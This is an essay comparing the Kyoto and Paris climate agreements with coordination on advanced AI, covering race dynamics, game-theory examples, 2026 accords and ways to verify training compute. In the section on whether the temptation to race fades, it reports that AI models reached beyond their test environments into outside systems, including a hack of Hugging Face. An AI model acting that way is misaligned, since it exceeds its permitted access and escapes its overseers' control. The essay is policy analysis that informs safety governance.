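# How far the Kyoto and Paris climate agreements are a guide to coordinating on advanced AI

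## What did Kyoto and Paris achieve, and why are they compared with AI?

The Kyoto Protocol (1997) and the Paris Agreement (2015) are the two main treaties under which governments have tried to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Both were made under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty agreed at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit that sets general aims but no national limits. Kyoto set binding limits for a group of richer countries, while under Paris, each country is asked to choose its own limits. Global emissions kept rising under both, although more slowly over the past decade.

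People who want an international agreement on advanced AI cite Kyoto and Paris, sometimes as warnings and sometimes as models. Such an agreement would have to restrain frontier developers, the companies and state projects that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Climate change and advanced AI are similar in that the harm crosses borders, no world government can order anyone to stop, and each party has a reason to leave the restraint to others. How far the treaties are a guide to AI depends on why they turned out as they did.

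### Kyoto: binding limits for some

Governments settled the two most important features of Kyoto before they bargained over any numbers. At a meeting in Berlin in 1995, they decided that the emissions limits would be legally binding and would apply only to wealthier states, as the political scientists Held and Roger recount in *Three Models of Global Climate Governance*. For the rest of the design, negotiators borrowed from the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the successful treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

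The scheme set the industrialised countries a collective goal of emitting about 5% less between 2008 and 2012 than in 1990. Negotiators then divided this goal into national targets. Many countries had to cut by 8%, while a few could let their emissions rise. Each government chose its own policies. A country that could not cut enough at home could buy unused allowances from another country or pay for emission-saving projects abroad. If it still missed its target, it would face a stricter one in the next period.

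That penalty could only affect a country that stayed for the next period. In 2011 Canada was going to miss its target by a wide margin, so it announced that it was leaving. It gave as its reason that neither the United States nor China had limits under the treaty.

China and India had no targets because developing countries had refused them. Developing countries rejected even voluntary commitments when these were proposed during the talks, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the problem. This kept the United States out of the treaty. In July 1997, months before the text was final, the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the country should not sign a climate treaty that bound it without also binding developing countries, or that would seriously harm its economy. The Clinton administration signed anyway but never asked the Senate for approval, and the Bush administration rejected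 the treaty in 2001.

Kyoto could take effect only once 55 countries had ratified it, including enough industrialised ones to account for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. With the largest emitter out, Kyoto could not reach the 55% threshold without Russia, which used its position to extract concessions. The treaty entered into force in 2005. Japan and Russia declined to take part in a second round of targets, which ran to 2020.

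Most countries with Kyoto targets met them, but Held and Roger report that many researchers attribute this largely to causes outside the treaty. Russia is the clearest case. Its emissions had fallen far below the 1990 baseline because Soviet industry had collapsed, so it met its target without trying and had surplus allowances left to sell. Leakage is also a problem, because when a factory moves to a country without limits, emissions fall in one national account and rise in another. To isolate Kyoto's own effect, researchers would have to estimate what each country would have emitted without it, which is hard because the period includes both an economic collapse in eastern Europe and a global recession after 2008.

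Global emissions rose, by 44% between 1997 and 2012 according to Harvard's course slides *The Kyoto Protocol & The Paris Agreement*. That looks too high for greenhouse gases as a whole. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports a UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimate of 1.7% average annual growth from 1990 to 2015, which comes to about 29% over fifteen years. The true number is probably somewhat higher than 29%, because growth was faster after 2000 than in the 1990s, and the 44% may count only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. On either figure, most of the growth came from countries that Kyoto did not limit.

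### Paris: everyone, on their own terms

The change of approach was largely unplanned. In Copenhagen in 2009, governments failed to agree on a larger successor to Kyoto. In the last days of the meeting, heads of state settled for a non-binding political statement in which each country would announce what it was willing to do. By the end of 2012, 86 countries had made pledges of some kind, including 44 developing countries, which Kyoto had left out.

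The Paris Agreement gave the same idea a legal framework. Every five years, each party must submit a nationally determined contribution, a climate target it sets for itself, and each new target is expected to go further than the last. Every two years, each party reports on its emissions and progress, and experts review the report. A "global stocktake", also held every five years, compares the parties' collective progress with the shared goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying for 1.5°C. Countries are legally required to set a target and report on it, but not to meet it. The treaty has a compliance committee, but its mandate describes it as "non-adversarial and non-punitive". This kind of arrangement, in which parties choose their own commitments, report on them and revise them periodically, without penalties for missing them, is usually called pledge and review.

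Leaving the Paris Agreement is also easy, though the first US withdrawal was slow. Under Article 28, a party may give notice once the agreement has been in force for it for three years, and its withdrawal takes effect a year after that notice. Because of this clause, the United States did not leave until November 2020, although President Trump had announced the withdrawal in June 2017. The country rejoined under President Biden in early 2021. Its second withdrawal took only the one-year notice period, beginning in January 2025 and taking effect in January 2026, according to the IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026).

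Participation has been the great success of Paris, but many parties have been late to submit new targets. Targets for 2035 were due in February 2025, and only 60 parties, under a third, had filed them by the end of that September, according to UN News (2025). By the end of the year, 128 parties had filed, covering about 78% of global emissions, according to UNDP (2026), the UN's development agency. A more serious problem is that the targets are too weak. The agreement's design depends on each round being stronger than the one before, but the IEA, the intergovernmental energy agency, found that the new round does not imply faster annual cuts than the previous one did.

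UNEP's latest Emissions Gap Report, published on 21 October 2026, gives the state of things after a decade:

- If current policies continue, the world will warm by 2.8°C this century.
- If countries also deliver their pledges in full, the figure is 2.6°C.
- If they meet their longer-term net-zero targets on top of that, it is 2.1°C.

Even the last of these misses the goal. The middle figure is also worse than a year earlier, when UNEP's range was 2.3 to 2.5°C. The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026) attributes the change to the US withdrawal and revised estimates of past emissions, and says the pledges filed since the previous report made a negligible difference. The pledges would cut global emissions by 11 to 15% between 2025 and 2035, but the lowest path that still returns to 1.5°C by 2100 requires a 45% cut.

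The same report also has some better news. Emissions have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, less than half the earlier rate, and solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions and 124 increased them, according to UNEP's executive summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). It is as hard to say how much of the slowdown Paris caused as it was for Kyoto. Cheap solar panels would have spread without a treaty, though perhaps not as fast.

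The annual conferences continue, with mixed results. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that countries at the most recent one, in Antalya in November 2026, failed to agree on the planned "pact". Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for insisting on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of the EU, and others would assign the blame differently. The parties also failed to agree on guidance about what a national target should contain, a failure that was less noticed but bears more directly on how Paris works.

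### Strict terms against wide participation

The two treaties seem to illustrate a trade-off between binding commitments and wide participation. Kyoto set binding limits but lost the largest emitter before it took effect, while Paris includes almost every country but doesn't require any of them to meet their targets. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, call this the dilemma of breadth and depth, and were among the first to apply it to AI. They argue that a strong central institution for AI would probably have to "restrict membership to have teeth, or lose its teeth to have wide participation".

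In their account of Paris, negotiators knew that the US Senate would not ratify binding targets, so they wrote an agreement with few legal obligations, which a president could join without the Senate. This weakened the terms for all the parties, and US membership was only temporary because the next president could also leave without the Senate. This suggests that softening an AI treaty until the US accepts it may not keep the US in it.

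Cihon and colleagues think that giving up on a single comprehensive deal could ease the dilemma. A smaller group of states could go ahead without waiting for everyone, or negotiators could split the subject into separate treaties so that a major power can sign some and refuse others.

Two treaties are weak evidence for a general rule, however, and Kyoto doesn't isolate the effect of strictness, because the Senate objected to China's exemption at least as much as to the limits themselves. An equally strict treaty that also bound China might have answered that objection, but China would have had to agree, and it had refused even a voluntary target. The Montreal Protocol is both strict and universal. Strict terms do deter states, but how much depends on what compliance costs them and whether their rivals are bound too.

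### Is Paris a failure?

The Paris agreement's defenders say that its weakness was deliberate. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former president of the American Society of International Law, made the boldest version of this case in Project Syndicate days after the agreement was reached, calling Paris "the only approach that could work". She argued that fixed obligations would be out of date by the time 195 countries had agreed on them, and that no single set could suit such different countries. In her view, published targets and regular reports would give journalists, campaigners and businesses something to hold governments to, and countries would compete to do better.

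Countries have mostly not competed to outdo each other. Many have filed their targets late, and the targets for 2035 do not imply faster annual cuts than those for 2030 did. An experiment from the time, described by Held and Roger, gave some reason to expect this. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of volunteers choose a shared target, make individual pledges and then pay into a common pot, with or without a review of the pledges. Review raised the targets and pledges but had only a small effect on what people paid in. The experiment did not include voters, lobbyists or newspapers, through which Slaughter expected the pressure to come. Still, over the following decade countries broadly did the same, making bold promises and delivering modestly on them.

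The more modest defence is more convincing. Browne (2025), in *The Paris Agreement's weakness is also its strength*, concedes that the agreement has not been effective so far, but points out that it has survived a pandemic, several wars and two departures by the world's largest economy because it requires too little of countries for any of them to need to destroy it. She also rightly insists on comparing Paris with a world that had no agreement. Studies find that warming would be higher without climate policy, though they credit the agreement itself with only a moderate effect. Browne considers Paris to be working as long as countries deliver updated plans on time and each plan is more ambitious than the last. Paris did badly on this reasonable test in the 2025 round.

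Held and Roger think Paris is less promising than its admirers claimed but better than its worst critics allow, mainly because a second Kyoto was never politically possible. If they are right, the fair criticism of Paris is that it has been too slow for the problem, though nobody has shown that a stricter treaty with fewer members would have been faster.

### Who brings the comparison to AI

Some writers treat Kyoto as a warning. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, last updated in February 2025, warns that the biggest contributors to AI risk might stay outside a binding AI treaty, as the United States stayed outside Kyoto. It adds that the parallel is limited, since China and the United States are competing directly in AI and may be even less willing to restrain themselves there. It still ends hopefully, because rivals did sign the Paris Agreement.

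Others say they want to copy Paris. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, a column of August 2026, the former Spanish foreign minister Palacio praises its voluntary commitments, regular updates and broad membership. But her proposal goes much further than Paris, with common definitions of frontier models, mandatory incident reports, independent testing of dangerous systems, verification in the style of nuclear treaties, and political bodies that can impose consequences on those who ignore their commitments. Paris has no such consequences, which is a large part of why so many countries joined. Palacio's agreement would be much closer to Kyoto in imposing consequences, which drove members away from Kyoto. It could still be a good idea, but the wide membership of Paris is not evidence that states would sign it.

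*Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement*, a 2026 paper on the website of the National University of Singapore's law faculty, stays closer to the Paris model. It starts from the same dilemma, that imposing goals from above does not bring in more countries, but leaving countries completely free to set their own does not produce results. It proposes combining voluntary commitments, peer accountability and shared global goals, introduced in phases, with allowances and technical help for developing countries and separate layers of rules for different uses of AI. This would suit efforts to align national regulations, where a country loses little by joining. It is much less clear whether it would restrain a frontier developer that expects to gain from continuing.

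A third group would rather not choose a precedent. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) grew out of a workshop on international bodies for aviation, nuclear power, finance and physics, along with the UN's climate science panel. The company concluded that asking which institution AI governance should resemble is less useful than asking which jobs need doing, such as monitoring severe risks, setting common standards and building scientific agreement. Microsoft sells AI and has an interest in how governments regulate it, but the advice is sensible. AI governance could, for example, adopt the five-year review from Paris without the lack of penalties. The advice leaves open whether a part that worked in one institution will work in another.

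Climate negotiators modelled Kyoto on the Montreal Protocol, which dealt with a small family of ozone-depleting chemicals. A limited number of firms made them, and industry could replace them at a bearable cost. Carbon dioxide comes from nearly everything that burns fuel, so Kyoto copied Montreal's binding targets without the conditions that had made them acceptable. Kyoto and Paris are likewise a guide to AI only where the features that produced their results are also present in the case of AI. The United States rejected Kyoto over costly limits that exempted a rival. Paris won nearly universal membership by asking for promises that were easy to make and carried no penalty if broken.

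## Does having few frontier developers make agreement easier if each gains from racing?

Nearly 200 governments had to accept the Paris Agreement, whereas a handful of companies, almost all of them American or Chinese, train the most capable AI models. Agreement ought to be easier in a small group, because each member receives a larger share of the benefit of its own restraint. This weakens free riding, a central problem of climate policy, in which a party benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. But having few AI developers doesn't remove their race incentive, which is the gain a developer expects from continuing while its rivals hold back, or the loss it fears from holding back while they continue.

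### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that every party values full safety at 100 and gives up 10 by restraining itself. With 100 equal parties, one party's restraint supplies a hundredth of the safety, which is worth 1 to that party, so a party that acts alone loses 9 overall. If all the parties restrained themselves, each would be 90 better off, but each would do better still if only the other 99 did so.

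With only two parties, each party's restraint supplies half the safety, which is worth 50 to that party. Its net gain from restraint is 40 whatever the other does, so it no longer does better by free riding.

The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a shared benefit to supply it even if nobody else helps. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 Oxford paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies the idea to the great powers, which might set and enforce safety standards for their own reasons and protect everyone else in the process. It also warns that great powers acting separately may provoke each other into more racing.

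The example can include that warning by adding a gain from leading and a loss from falling behind. If the rival restrains, a party gets 90 by restraining too, or 50 plus the gain from leading if it races. If the rival races, the party gets 40 minus the loss from falling behind if it restrains, and nothing if it races. Racing therefore pays again against a rival that restrains once the gain exceeds 40, and against a rival that races once the loss exceeds 40. If both exceed 40, both parties race and each gets 0 instead of 90. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint cooperation.

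So far, each party's restraint has been useful on its own. But if one uncontrolled AI system anywhere could do the damage, safety may require both parties to restrain themselves. If either party races, both then lose all the safety, so joint restraint can hold even when the incentive to race is much stronger. It holds if each party trusts the other and the gain from leading is below 90. This is a Stag Hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating if the other cooperates too.

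The table shows what one party gets in each case. Where there is a race incentive, the gain from leading and the loss from falling behind are both set at 50.

| | Both restrain | It races, rival restrains | It restrains, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each supplies half the safety, no race incentive | 90 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Each supplies half the safety, race incentive of 50 | 90 | 100 | −10 | 0 |
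| Safety requires both, race incentive of 50 | 90 | 50 | −60 | 0 |

Trust matters a great deal in the last row, because a party that holds back alone gets the worst result in the table. It should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 60% likely to do the same. With a race incentive of 80, that threshold rises to 90%.

Real AI development is probably somewhere between the last two rows, since one careful developer lowers the chance of an accident without ruling one out. The example also overstates how readily small groups cooperate. China emits about 30% of the world's greenhouse gases, rather than the 1% the example assumes for each party, so on these numbers it would gain 20 by cutting alone, yet it refused binding limits for decades. Governments evidently thought that cutting emissions cost much more than a tenth of what a safe climate was worth to them, and they could think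 the same about AI.

### How few is few?

*Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by someone who has spent a career on climate change, contrasts the billions of people who emit greenhouse gases with the few companies at the frontier of AI and the one or two dozen governments whose choices matter. Its author expects that this may change. Grey and Segerie (2025) take nearly the opposite view in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, listing "more diverse actors" among the features that make AI harder to govern than the climate.

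People who disagree about how many parties an AI agreement needs are probably counting different things. Very few organisations can train a frontier model, but many can adapt one, build products on it or misuse it. An agreement to limit frontier training needs only those few organisations, while an agreement on how people use AI would need almost everyone, much as a climate treaty does.

Even the small group of frontier developers has no clear boundary. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and only some months behind the leaders. If only the leading companies paused, other developers would reach the same level some months later. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI governance institute, who argue that controlling which systems get built becomes less feasible as developers multiply, so societies must also prepare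 to absorb the harm. If they are right, an agreement that relies on there being few developers will work only for a limited time.

Theory gives some support to the view that having fewer developers is safer. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which each team chooses how much care to take, care slows a team down, and the winner's level of care determines the chance of disaster. Extra teams and greater enmity between them generally made disaster more likely, especially when cutting corners counted for more than skill. However, if skill mattered enough and each team knew only its own skill, more teams could lower the risk. A team with no rivals would take full care in this model, but a single rival is enough to change that, so a reduction from ten developers to two would help without ending the race.

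### What a party gives up by stopping

In the commercial race that Grey and Segerie describe, one company cuts its safety testing to release a model sooner, expecting to gain customers. Its competitors do the same to avoid losing them. All of them end up roughly where they started, with less safety than any of them wanted.

Competition does not always have this result. Drug companies race each other to market, but regulators can refuse an untested drug and courts can make the manufacturer pay for harm, so a company that skipped the tests would probably lose money. In the same way, a government could remove much of the commercial incentive to race for AI companies under its own laws, without a treaty. The race between states is harder to address, because neither the United States nor China can regulate the other's companies.

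US officials have been open about that race. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), President Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called the US lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. When the US Senate turned against Kyoto, it also worried about China, but it feared higher costs for American industry rather than a military threat.

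The size of the loss from falling behind is uncertain, and the people who estimate it often have an interest in a high number. *Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that talk of an arms race may suit American developers who want to avoid strict rules at home. It also argues that the climate movement was mostly wrong about China, which helped to wreck the Copenhagen summit but now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. That record is a good reason not to assume China won't cooperate, but it is weaker evidence that China would accept restraint that required sacrifice, because making solar panels was also good business.

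Cheap solar power also lowers the cost of restraint. In the worked example, once that cost falls below 1, even one party among 100 gains by acting alone, so free riding stops being a problem. AI has no such substitute at present, since nobody can offer a safer technology that does what frontier models do for the same money. The promised benefits of AI are also larger than those of fossil fuels, which nobody ever claimed would cure cancer, as *Notes from the other existential risk* points out.

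The nearest equivalent would be safety techniques that let developers continue at little extra cost or risk. But as Blomquist and colleagues point out, some safety work also makes models more capable, which gives states a reason to keep that work to themselves.

### Does the temptation to race ever fade?

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) makes a more pessimistic argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It ranks outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) for two players and for humanity as a whole. In the short run, climate change is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which polluting while the other player cuts emissions ranks 4 and joint cuts rank 3. As the damage builds up, polluting alone falls to 3 and joint cuts rise to 4 for everyone, so the game becomes a Stag Hunt.

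With AGI, according to the essay, that change never comes. Joint restraint is best for humanity, but each player still ranks winning alone above it. The essay gives three reasons:

- Overfishing empties the sea and so shrinks the prize for overfishing, whereas a lead in AI may grow with use.
- Countries make climate decisions again and again over decades, but the race to AGI may have only one decisive round.
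- Everyone can see a collapsing fishery, while a rival's lead or its lax safety culture is largely hidden.

This is too optimistic about climate. Worse damage raises the value of cooperation for every country without giving any country a larger share of the benefit from its own cuts. If the value of safety in the worked example rises from 100 to 500, one party among 100 still gives up 10 for a benefit of 5. The record of Paris fits this better than it fits a Stag Hunt, since mounting damage has not led countries to promise faster cuts. Where emissions growth has slowed, cheap clean power looks like a better explanation than a shift to a Stag Hunt.

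The AI half is stronger, but the claim about hidden failures is less convincing now. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems. So the public can see at least some of the warning signs, though that hasn't settled much. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes how one such incident, a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, caused shock until people replied that it was a test with the guardrails deliberately off, and then the news moved on.

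Nuclear weapons are a counterexample, since they also offered a large advantage to whoever got ahead, and states still agreed on some limits. The essay argues that AI lacks the conditions that made those limits possible. A state that loses a race to superintelligence may have no way to retaliate, AI training is harder to detect than a nuclear test, and states may have years to negotiate rather than decades. The retaliation argument assumes that the winner's lead would be decisive and lasting, which the essay itself treats as contested.

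Its best objection to its own argument is that there may be no real prize, because winning is worth having only if the winner can control what it has built, and haste makes that less likely. In the worked example, a prize of 80 that a racer expects to keep only half the time is worth 40, the point at which racing stops being worthwhile when each party supplies half the safety. If losing control would also harm the racer, the prize is worth less than 40. So the dilemma lasts only as long as both players believe they can win the race and keep control of what they build.

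This argument holds only if developers share more than a general belief that racing is dangerous. A developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can accept the danger and still conclude that it should be in front. Developers would have to agree roughly on how likely each of them is to lose control, and experts are far from agreeing on that.

### Can an agreement shut outsiders out?

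Countries that refuse to sign a climate treaty still benefit when others cut emissions. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to deter this free-riding in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, no large group of countries was stable without penalties, but fairly modest tariffs were enough to sustain one. Neither Kyoto nor Paris has trade penalties for non-members, though the Montreal Protocol did restrict trade with countries outside it.

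Outsiders benefit from AI safety, as they do from a stable climate, whether or not they join an agreement, but they can be denied advanced chips. Few companies can make these chips, and a frontier developer needs them in very large numbers. A chip embargo could also do more than a tariff on countries outside a climate agreement. The tariff makes an outsider poorer but leaves it free to pollute, whereas an outsider without chips has trouble training a frontier model.

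The United States already uses its control over chips, but not to reward anyone for joining an agreement. Bessent said in November that the H200, a second-tier chip made by the American company Nvidia, was still the best that China could buy under licence. The Commerce Department had just moved to restrict Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres as well. Restrictions that apply whatever China does give it no reason to join an agreement. To make chips a benefit of membership, Washington would have to offer China more of them in return for restraint, and so give up part of the lead it is trying to protect.

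The offer may also be losing its value. Bessent noted that China had ordered few H200s while it built up its own chip industry, though he thought that industry was probably many years behind. Chip supply gives the United States the most leverage over countries with no chip industry of their own, and most of those are not in the race. That leverage could keep newcomers out of a deal between the United States and China, but it is unlikely to get the two countries to make a deal.

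### What companies and governments have agreed

On 29 September 2026, senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The first five develop AI and Nvidia supplies the chips, so the signatories are a highly concentrated group.

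The two-page accord describes four layers of controls. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into outside systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent outside auditor. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and see that problems get fixed.

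The outside audit is a strength, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution objects, in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord resembles the voluntary pledges of Paris in this respect, although Paris at least has parties report to each other. The accord also addresses how carefully companies develop AI but sets no point at which they should stop, so it does little to reduce the incentive to race, and no Chinese company signed it.

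France tried to bring in a wider group with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which ten companies and six countries signed on 9 November. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French Center for AI Safety complained that it was too weak. The advantage of needing only a few parties to agree quickly disappears when some of the most important ones stay out, and signatories such as Norway and Bahrain cannot make up for the absence of the United States and China.

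The two governments have been talking to each other separately. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Bessent said before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

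The Shenzhen meeting produced less than that. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent announced afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military decision. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a new US rule restricting China's access to AI chips took effect on the day the leaders met.

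This roughly fits the worked example. Neither country gains much from a machine that starts a war by accident, and a hotline requires them to give up almost nothing, so the incentive to race is small in both cases. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". The channel could still be worth having, because it might start to build the trust that joint restraint requires. So far, though, the two governments have agreed only on measures that slow neither of them down.

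One company has slowed down on its own. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (making models pursue what their developers intend). Smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay and found it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

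On that estimate, the world gains one day for every 14 to 21 days that Anthropic waits. So even in a field this small, restraint by one leading developer looks more like a contribution from one of many parties than from one of two. Anthropic's decision shows that a developer will sometimes accept a disadvantage without a promise from its rivals. But Anthropic chose a delay short enough that it was unlikely to lose its place, and the incentive to race would grow with each further month of delay.

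Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed common capability limits, which would deal with this problem more directly. If every frontier developer stopped at the same level, none would fall behind, so each would have much less to lose from restraint. But each could still gain by secretly going further, and would gain more if everyone else kept to the limit. Developers could accept such a limit only if they had some way to tell whether their rivals had stopped.

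## Is computing power easier to verify than emissions?

Outsiders cannot see how capable an unreleased model is, so most proposals for limiting AI would count something physical. The usual choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Verification means that others check a party's count rather than relying on its own report.

Climate treaties have managed with fairly weak verification. If a country secretly burns extra coal, it harms each of the others only slightly, and finding out years later does them little further harm. A developer that secretly kept training could take the lead, so an AI agreement would need better checks. Large training runs leave more visible traces than most emissions, but compute predicts danger much less reliably than carbon dioxide emissions predict warming.

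### How countries count emissions

Countries calculate most of their emissions instead of measuring them. The IPCC (2008), the UN's climate science panel, gives the basic equation in a primer on its guidelines:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

For a power station, the activity is burning coal, and the emission factor is the carbon dioxide each tonne gives off, roughly 2 tonnes depending on the coal's quality. A station that burns a million tonnes therefore emits about 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. This method suits fuel because companies record what they sell, and the fuel's chemistry largely determines how much carbon dioxide it gives off. Landfill emissions are harder to estimate because rubbish gives off methane for years after it arrives, and emissions from forests are harder still. Each country adds up the emissions from its sectors in a national inventory, excluding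 those from fuel for international shipping and flights, which it reports separately.

Under Kyoto, teams of experts reviewed industrialised countries' emissions inventories every year. The treaty's rules, as set out by the UN climate convention (UNFCCC 2012), allowed reviewers to adjust a country's figures, and their reports went to a Compliance Committee. *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*, a discussion paper from the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, estimates that the reviews took about 4,000 working days a year for some 40 countries. That is the full-time work of fewer than 20 people, a small effort for a treaty of this size.

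The same paper found that the reviews had barely changed the totals. In later submissions, countries revised their estimates of 2008 emissions up about as often as down, mostly by less than 3%, which is smaller than the uncertainty in a national total (generally 3 to 8%). The inventories may already have been good, but the reviewers could also have missed errors in the underlying statistics, because they checked whether a country had followed the agreed method and did not compare the result against independent measurements.

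China's coal figures contained such an error, although China had no Kyoto target and did not go through this annual review. In 2015 the New York Times reported that the country had been burning up to 17% more coal a year than its government had disclosed. For 2012 the difference was about 600 million tonnes of coal, which would add around a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The correction came from China's own economic census. In 2021 the Washington Post compared the reports of 196 countries with independent estimates and found a larger gap, with between 8.5 and 13.3 billion tonnes of emissions a year missing. Even the lower figure is more than the United States emits. Much of the gap came from how countries account for land, including how much carbon they say their forests absorb.

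Paris extended reporting to developing countries under common rules, with some discretion for the poorest countries and small islands. By 17 November 2026, almost two years after the deadline for the first reports, countries had submitted 140 of them and experts had completed 112 reviews, according to a draft decision from the Antalya conference, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). The next reports are due at the end of December, according to UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*.

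Scientists can also check emissions inventories independently. Satellites can spot a large methane leak from a single gas well, and researchers can combine air measurements with wind models to estimate what a region emits. Carbon dioxide is difficult to check this way because plants and oceans exchange far more of it with the air than people emit. These methods are therefore better at finding particular leaks than at auditing a whole country's emissions.

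### How to count training compute

The calculation for a training run is about as simple as the one for coal:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × time in seconds

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips at 40% of their capacity for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Multiplying these figures gives about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

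Two existing laws use compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a rule applies. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The run in the example would pass the European threshold on its third day and the Californian one after about 29 days. Neither law requires the run to stop, but crossing the threshold brings duties such as assessing risks or publishing information. Regulators rely heavily on what developers report, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

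A developer can do this sum very accurately, because data centres log how their chips are used. A rival government has to estimate each number. It can learn something about the number of chips and their performance from the chip trade, since few companies design or make advanced AI chips. For instance, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) uses these two numbers to estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. A rival may also be able to detect large data centres, because they need a great deal of electricity and cooling, and the cooling equipment usually sits outdoors.

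### What satellites showed at Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye estimated its computing power for the research group Epoch AI without access to the site (*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*).

They bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on and around the buildings. From the type and size of these units, they worked out how much heat the buildings could shed, and so how much power the computers inside could draw. One group of buildings had so little cooling that it was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four others could together support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

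The images also helped show which buildings were running. Moving fans left coloured "ghosts" in some pictures, and water vapour hung over at least one cooling tower. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) adds parked cars and a local government announcement to the evidence. Three of the four buildings appeared to be in use. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's estimated sales to infer which chips the buildings contained, assuming a four-month delay before installation.

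Their result is equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% range: 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This is far less precise than a national emissions inventory, though the comparison is a little unfair because countries compile their inventories with full access to their own records.

Even this wide range is useful for checking a compute threshold. If the whole site trained one model for 90 days, on the assumptions of the worked example, it would perform between 1.1 × 10^26 and 4.4 × 10^26 operations. Both figures are above the Californian threshold, so outsiders can tell that the site is big enough to train a model that exceeds it. But they cannot tell whether anyone there has done so. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many users, and the cooling towers would look the same whether the chips were answering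 customers' questions or training a frontier model.

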